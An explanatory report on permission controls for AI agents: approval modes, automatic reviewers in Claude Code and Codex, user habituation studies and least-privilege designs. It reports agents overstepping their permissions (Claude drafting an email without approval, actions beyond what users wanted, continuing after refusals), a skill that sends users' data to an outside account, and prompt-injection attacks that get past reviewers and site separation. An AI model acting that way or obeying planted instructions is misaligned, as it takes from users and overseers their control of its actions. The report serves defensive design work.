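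Most products ask again when the agent is about to use a tool. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Google's *Manage agent permissions* describes a choice between "Allow" and "Always allow" for the agent in Android Studio, a program for writing Android apps. Permission to write files there also covers all the related tools, much like Android's permission groups on phones.

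Claude did not always ask for permission before using a tool set to "Needs approval". In one test by Michael and Roesner, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the instruction. Users could prevent this only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool entirely.

Agents that use a web browser can ask for permission to use each site, much as a user can grant a browser extension's host permissions one at a time. OpenAI lists visiting a new website among the actions that need approval in Codex, its coding agent. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings when Michael and Roesner tried it. It used Gmail in that browser without needing permission, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission to use Gmail.

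### Coding agents and their modes

Coding agents raise the most questions, because writing and testing a program takes a great many commands. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists six ways to run Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

| Mode | What happens when Claude tries to act |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user approves most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Claude edits files and runs common file commands in the project folder; the user approves most other things |
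| Plan | Claude reads files and proposes a plan; editing normally waits until the user approves it |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions instead of the user |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses anything that would have needed a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs without a prompt or a review |

Users can also write rules that always allow or always block particular actions. Blocking rules apply in every mode, even when the user bypasses permissions.

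Codex relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default read and edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it has no network access. It asks before going beyond those limits. A full-access mode removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

The sandbox spares users most permission decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user.

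### A model that answers for the user

Claude Code originally asked about every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That announcement, dated 24 March 2026, introduced an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Claude Code allows actions that change nothing, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can check afterwards.
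2. A fast check gives a yes or no on other actions, unless one of the user's own rules already allows them. Anthropic tuned this check to block when in doubt.
3. If the fast check blocks an action, the reviewer considers it again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. If the reviewer still blocks it, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

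The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and a prompt injection on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

Anthropic tested this version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not authorized it to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic warned that someone who already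 checked every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode.

OpenAI added a similar reviewer to Codex in April 2026, though users had to switch it on. In the snapshot described by Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of the 720 actions outside the sandbox. Codex found another way after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user faced three interruptions instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it, and it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

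### What Claude Code's users approve

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Its announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), supports the change by reporting that users had approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it had reported earlier in the year. However, they had rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

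Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough evidence for that, because most commands are harmless. Codex's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, and fatigue can't explain that rate. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because someone who rejects a plan can tell Claude what to change and may just want the program built differently.

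People's settings give clearer evidence that they wanted fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow every command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Trębacz and colleagues also found such rules among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permissions bypassed.

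### One dangerous command per tester

To measure whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

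Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the tester and the reviewer, 943 of the commands would have failed, just six more than with the reviewer alone.

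Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like the habituation that Felt and colleagues suspected in 2012 but could not observe. Some of the drop may instead occur because people who approve everything quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

The study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. Wrong approvals didn't harm the testers, because the code and data weren't theirs, and paid testers have a reason to avoid delaying the session. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also chose the commands, built the reviewer and had an interest in the result, because auto mode makes long unattended sessions practical. Reviewers and people might both do worse on commands whose danger depends on what the user meant, like many of the 52 real cases. Still,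 the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is less convincing. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign people to a mode, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, it also does not show how often harm occurs overall.

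Two outside companies tested Anthropic's reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permissions bypassed, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves, and the test is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works.

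On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The August data covers only Claude Code, where the agent typically runs commands for a programmer. People use the other apps for different work, so the approval rate and the testers' results may not apply to them.

### How careful programmers think they are

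Programmers describe themselves as more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. In addition, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests all looked similar.

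In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Phone users likewise refuse unexpected requests more often. The answers are only a rough guide to what people pay attention to, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. The survey was also voluntary and spread through professional contacts and online forums, so it may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

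Many respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator rights on their computer (56.1%). These limits are hard to reconcile with the rules found in Claude Code's settings. A programmer who would refuse an agent's request to read a password file may already have allowed every Python command, which could read the same file without a prompt.

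Some agents did more than people expected without exceeding their permissions. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Continuing after a refusal is normal for these products, since Anthropic and OpenAI both design their agents to look for a safer alternative. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

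### When users write the rules

Rules set in advance seem to offer a way to keep people from approving requests just because they are tired of being asked. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

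One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the ten actions that an automatic reviewer passed on to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| | Approve every action (34 people) | Automatic reviewer (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
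|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, they still differed significantly from the first group but not from the reviewer group. They also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent on the rules. Yan recruited more than half of this group later, without random assignment, but the 94 people assigned at random gave a similar result.

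Most of the rules only postponed decisions, since 114 of the 140 said "ask". Participants in this group let 148 overreach actions through, 133 of which they had approved by hand. Part of the gap in the table's last row arises because people who chose "never" no longer saw those requests, so more lenient participants were the ones answering. That can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the total includes automatic blocks. Having rules may have made people less wary, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

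None of the day's tasks required private information, so "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it without stopping any useful work. Even so, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They didn't know in advance what the tasks would be, and someone who might later want help with a bank statement has a reason not to choose "never".

Overreach was not always harmful. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real user might welcome. But people also approved actions with more obvious risks. Among those whose rules required the assistant to ask them, 74% let it read their private messages and 48% let it post publicly that they were traveling.

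The people who answered every prompt in this study refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. These participants had only 18 decisions to make, worded in plain language, and supervising the assistant was their whole task. The testers were in the middle of coding and saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

### More access than the task needs

Felt and colleagues could measure an Android app's unneeded permissions by comparing its manifest with its code. An agent's task changes with every request, so access that is necessary for one request can be excessive for the next. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the measurement to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to teach an agent a procedure.

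SkillScope maps the actions that a skill can cause, picks out suspicious ones and generates requests that a user might make. It then runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. An action is over-privileged if the request did not authorize it or if the task still succeeds without it. For example, a skill called deep-work is supposed to track focused work sessions and draw a chart. When a user asks for the chart, the skill also makes the agent collect network settings and command history and send them to an outside Telegram account.

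In SkillScope, Wu and colleagues found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%). Manual checks of samples of the flagged skills confirmed about 94% of the findings. The over-privileged actions came from plain-language instructions in 5,541 skills and from code in 1,498, with some overlap. The 9.6% is not comparable with Stowaway's figure for Android apps because SkillScope counts what a skill does, not what it requests.

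Connectors can offer far more tools than a user needs. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of the official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector offered more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files. Someone who just wants summaries of proposed changes needs only a few of these tools, but a prompt injection could make the agent use any that are switched on.

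*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined the code of 2,562 connectors and found that 1,438 (56%) used network functions and 1,237 (48%) used system resources. These figures don't measure how much of that access is unnecessary, and a connector to an online service needs the network. None of these studies counted the account scopes that agents hold but don't use.

Agents also choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three weaker tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. The researchers made calls to the weaker tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. They counted a violation if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones.

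Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The test is strict, since a person whose first two attempts failed might also try something stronger. Companies have since released newer models, so the individual scores are dated.

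*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the scenarios with eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. This cut the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Adding irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it.

### How easily users can take access back

Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users change permissions after granting them. Android Studio lists its agent's permissions on a settings page, and Claude Code keeps its rules in editable settings files. But old approvals can remain after the reason for them is gone. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest "always allow" rules but leaves them in the file, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

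The exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it if the user reopened it from the history. The only remedies they found were operating system controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

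A survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang found that options for withdrawing access were sometimes missing or deceptive. Only six of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let people change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Under those two designs, an agent that works for hours in a single session would keep its access until it finished.

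## Which lessons from apps hold for agents

An app's code stays the same until the next update, and its manifest lists every permission it may request. An agent chooses its actions as it works, combines data from several services, and may follow instructions planted in a web page. People also use agents to avoid doing the work themselves, so every permission prompt removes part of the benefit. These differences make some findings about apps more relevant to agents and others less.

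### No list made in advance fits every task

The same agent may summarize a newsletter and clear out old mail, tasks that need very different access. Wu, Yang and colleagues therefore argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) that permission lists shown at installation suit agents poorly, except perhaps for connecting an account. Android users mostly ignored such lists, and the case against them is stronger for agents because even a careful reader could not work out from the list what an agent will do next month.

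Developers' tendency to request too much access carries over almost unchanged, because somebody still chooses the scopes when a company connects a chatbot to an account. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) compared the scopes that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with what the connectors' own tools needed. Six of the nine connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes allowing 50 functions, when scopes allowing 32 would have been enough. The extra functions included changing and deleting mail, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only.

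This applies Stowaway's comparison to online accounts, but it cannot show how much access a particular task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes applying least privilege to each tool call as well. The system would check three things that a phone permission does not: whether the current step needs the tool, which recipient or amount the call specifies, and how much data comes back.

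### Combined data and planted instructions

Phone permissions never controlled what an app did with data after reading it. That weakness matters more for agents, because they are often asked to move data between services, for example by finding a file in cloud storage and attaching it to an email. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent working on both sites can carry data between them. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes a working attack on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, that used prompt injection to make the agent bypass this separation.

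Prompt injection also strengthens the finding that unneeded access is dangerous even when the developer is honest. Someone who wanted to take over a browser extension had to find a bug in it or steal the developer's account, but an attacker can sometimes target an agent just by sending its user an email. The latest models resist most known injections, but limiting an agent's access also limits the damage when an injection succeeds.

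*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several of the ready-made frameworks that many developers use to build agents. It found that they restrict which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorized. An agent with legitimate access to an email tool can then send a message for an attacker who has no right to use that tool. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem.

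### People judge requests with less to go on

Phone users refused unexpected permission requests about twice as often as expected ones. They were usually looking at the app when the request appeared, and had often just pressed a button. But an agent's user may have left the room, and may not know which steps the task involves.

To study how people decide what data agents can share, Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about what the assistant could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. In five questions, the assistant also requested data the task did not need. Participants had first said which data they thought each task required. They shared the extra data 38% of the time when they recognized it as unnecessary and 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it.

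Expectations therefore still guide people's decisions, but an agent can more easily lead them to expect the wrong thing. This weakens the case for asking during use, which relied on people knowing what the app was doing. Participants also refused access that tasks needed, such as withholding passport information in 54% of requests. The situations were imagined, and the researchers had brought up privacy beforehand, so people may share more in practice.

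The evidence on habituation applies to agents without much adjustment, since Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts.

### What 94.4% accuracy covers

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers, as earlier researchers had done on phones. They gave a language model each person's past decisions, some personal details and privacy attitudes, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

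When the system answered only requests it was highly confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would answer about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

A program that approved every request would have been right 69% of the time, compared with the model's 85.1%, because people had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. Without a person's past decisions, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. With them, it still approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

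The test also left out the hardest cases. It used only "always share" and "never share" answers, but more than half of the answers in the study applied to a single occasion. A newer language model might do better, but as with prediction on phones, it would still have to guess what someone wants when their answer depends on the situation.

### MiniScope, IsolateGPT and Janus

MiniScope combines phone-style prompts with a calculation of the smallest sufficient access:

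1. The agent submits a plan listing the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of scopes that allows all of them.
3. The user chooses whether to allow any new scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes. It keeps the user's login credentials away from the agent.

Step 2 requires a calculation because scopes overlap. Suppose scope A allows 3 functions, B allows 4 and C allows 5. The agent needs to make two calls, one covered by A or C and the other by B or C. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives A and B, which together allow 7 functions if they do not overlap, but C alone covers both calls and allows only 5. MiniScope treats this as an optimization problem, finding the scopes that cover every call while allowing the fewest functions.

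Counting functions is a crude way to measure danger, because one function that deletes files can do more harm than ten that read them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether a single smallest set always exists.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time agents took to complete a request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, a model playing a cautious user had to confirm a quarter as many requests as it would have if asked about each function separately. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents completed, and no real users took part.

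*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea of the phone sandbox to chatbots with third-party apps. Each app runs separately with its own copy of the language model, and a central program passes requests between apps and prompts the user for permission. A flight-booking app that needs details from a health app must request them through the central program, whereas in an ordinary chatbot both apps' data would be in the same conversation.

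On standard test requests, IsolateGPT could do everything that a version without isolation could. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the requests. It keeps a travel app away from medical records, but it cannot detect whether the app has chosen an overpriced ticket.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for comparing permission designs and tried six designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, but no design was best in every situation. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, which Yan notes did not always suit later cases. Simulated users make it easy to compare many designs, but the researchers determine how careful or tired those users are.

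### Booking one trip under five designs

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip to a conference. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to make the designs easy to compare.

| Resource | What it holds | What the trip needs |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 10,000 messages | One search, three messages to read, one to send |
| Calendar | 500 entries | One look at a week with five entries, two new entries |
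| Files | 1,000 files | The employer's travel policy and a passport scan |
| Card | A $5,000 limit | Two payments totalling $900 |

The agent needs 12 actions: five with email, three with the calendar, two with files and two with the card. In the next table, excess access means access that the trip doesn't require and that the agent could use without another check by a person or a model.

| Design | User's decisions | Excess access |
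|---|---|---|
| Approval at installation | 1 | 9,997 messages, 495 calendar entries, 998 files, $4,100 |
| Prompt for each action | 12 | None |
| Ask on first use, by service | 4 | The same as approval at installation |
| System picker | 6 | Adding calendar entries |
| Automatic reviewer | 0 | None |

With the system picker, the user makes three selections, for the messages, the week and the files, then confirms both payments and the outgoing email. The agent adds calendar entries without asking, because they are easy to delete. The user also has to find the three messages, a task the agent would otherwise do.

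Asking for permission on first use gains very little over asking at installation here, because the trip uses all four services. On a phone, asking on first use spares people from approving permissions that an app never uses, but an agent that handles varied tasks will eventually use everything it is connected to.

Approving each action takes fairly little time. People who approved every action in Yan's study spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, so 12 prompts would take about a minute and a half. Having to be available at 12 separate moments is a greater burden. The number of prompts also grows with the work. If the agent had to read 30 messages instead of three, it would need 39 prompts, but asking only on first use would still take four.

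A MiniScope-style system would let the agent read mail but not delete it. But Gmail's read-only scope covers the whole mailbox, so the agent could still read the 9,997 messages it doesn't need. *AC4A* (2026) allows narrower permissions on services that support it. A user can write, for example, that the agent may see the calendar for July, and the system turns this into a permission that the user can check.

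Suppose one of the three messages contains hidden instructions to email the passport scan to a stranger. If the agent follows them, the email goes out under both approval at installation and ask on first use, because the user has already allowed the agent to send mail. With a prompt for each action, the user has to notice that the 13th request is different, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the one dangerous command they saw. An automatic reviewer would have to recognize the problem on its own.

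The agent can still read the scan, because the user selected it in the picker for the booking. Asking the user to confirm the email helps only if they read the recipient's address first. A rule that the agent may write only to addresses the user has supplied would stop the email even if the user didn't notice the wrong address.

### Advice for agent products

Agents should receive only the messages, files or dates a task needs, preferably ones the user has selected. System pickers on phones provide strong evidence that this reduces access, but there is little evidence from people using agents. The best objection is that selecting is part of the work people want to delegate. Pickers can also suit general-purpose tools badly, as they did with Syncthing. An agent could propose a selection for the user to confirm, but people readily share unnecessary data when they believe a task needs it.

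**Prompts should be rare and kept for consequential actions.** The evidence on habituation supports keeping them rare. Payments, messages to other people and permanent deletion deserve a prompt, while reading a selected file does not. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's access must be able to change as it works, but that consequential changes need different treatment.

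Cutting the number of prompts is less certain to improve decisions. In Yan's study, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18, and the two groups completed similar shares of the required actions, 97% and 94%. Fewer prompts are therefore useful mainly because they save effort. Yan suggests replacing some prompts with a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, but has not tested this.

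An agent's access should expire when its task ends unless the user chooses otherwise. People forget what they have granted, and an agent's task often has a clearer end than the use of an app. Wu and colleagues found that people making travel plans chose "always share" for cloud storage data in 18% of cases and "share, but ask me again next time" in 56%. This is good evidence that people want temporary access, though nobody has measured how much harm expiry prevents. *CreepScope* (2026) treats leftover access as a separate problem from checking each call, because an agent can pass every check and still keep access it no longer needs.

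Expiring permissions work badly for recurring jobs. An agent that prepares a report every Monday would stop and wait if its access ended on Sunday, much as Android's hibernation disabled apps that people rarely opened. Users could grant access for longer for such jobs. When access does end, every overlapping permission has to end too. *AC4A* warns that removing one permission may leave another that allows the same thing. Ending access also doesn't erase what the agent has stored, and the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reports that instructions planted in an agent's memory files can affect later sessions.

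**Visible logs.** A log should list what the agent read, sent and bought. The software that carries out the tool calls should write it, so that a mistaken agent cannot leave anything out. Phone users mostly missed indicator dots but often acted on daily messages with totals, so a short summary after each task is likely to work better than a page that people have to look for. The summary arrives too late to stop a payment, so it is most useful for actions that people can reverse and for deciding what to allow next time.

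The evidence from apps is strongest for **limits that do not rely on the user's attention**, such as a sandbox, a spending cap or a list of permitted recipients. Android's sandbox protects people who have never heard of it, and far fewer apps had access to messages and call logs after Google Play restricted that access. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that uses the user's task to set a limit on access before the agent reads any of the project's files. Text planted in those files cannot raise the limit, and agents that the first one starts cannot exceed it.

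Fixed limits also block legitimate work, as Google's rules did for Cerberus and Ugly Mugs. A limit set from a vague request may be too low to finish the task or too high to protect anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by the actions they wrongly refuse and the burden they put on users, as well as by the attacks they stop. Michael and Roesner found that none of 21 proposals combined little effort for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement by predictable code. Companies can still start with limits that are easy to state, such as the $900 in the trip example, and leave cases that need judgment to the user or an automatic reviewer.
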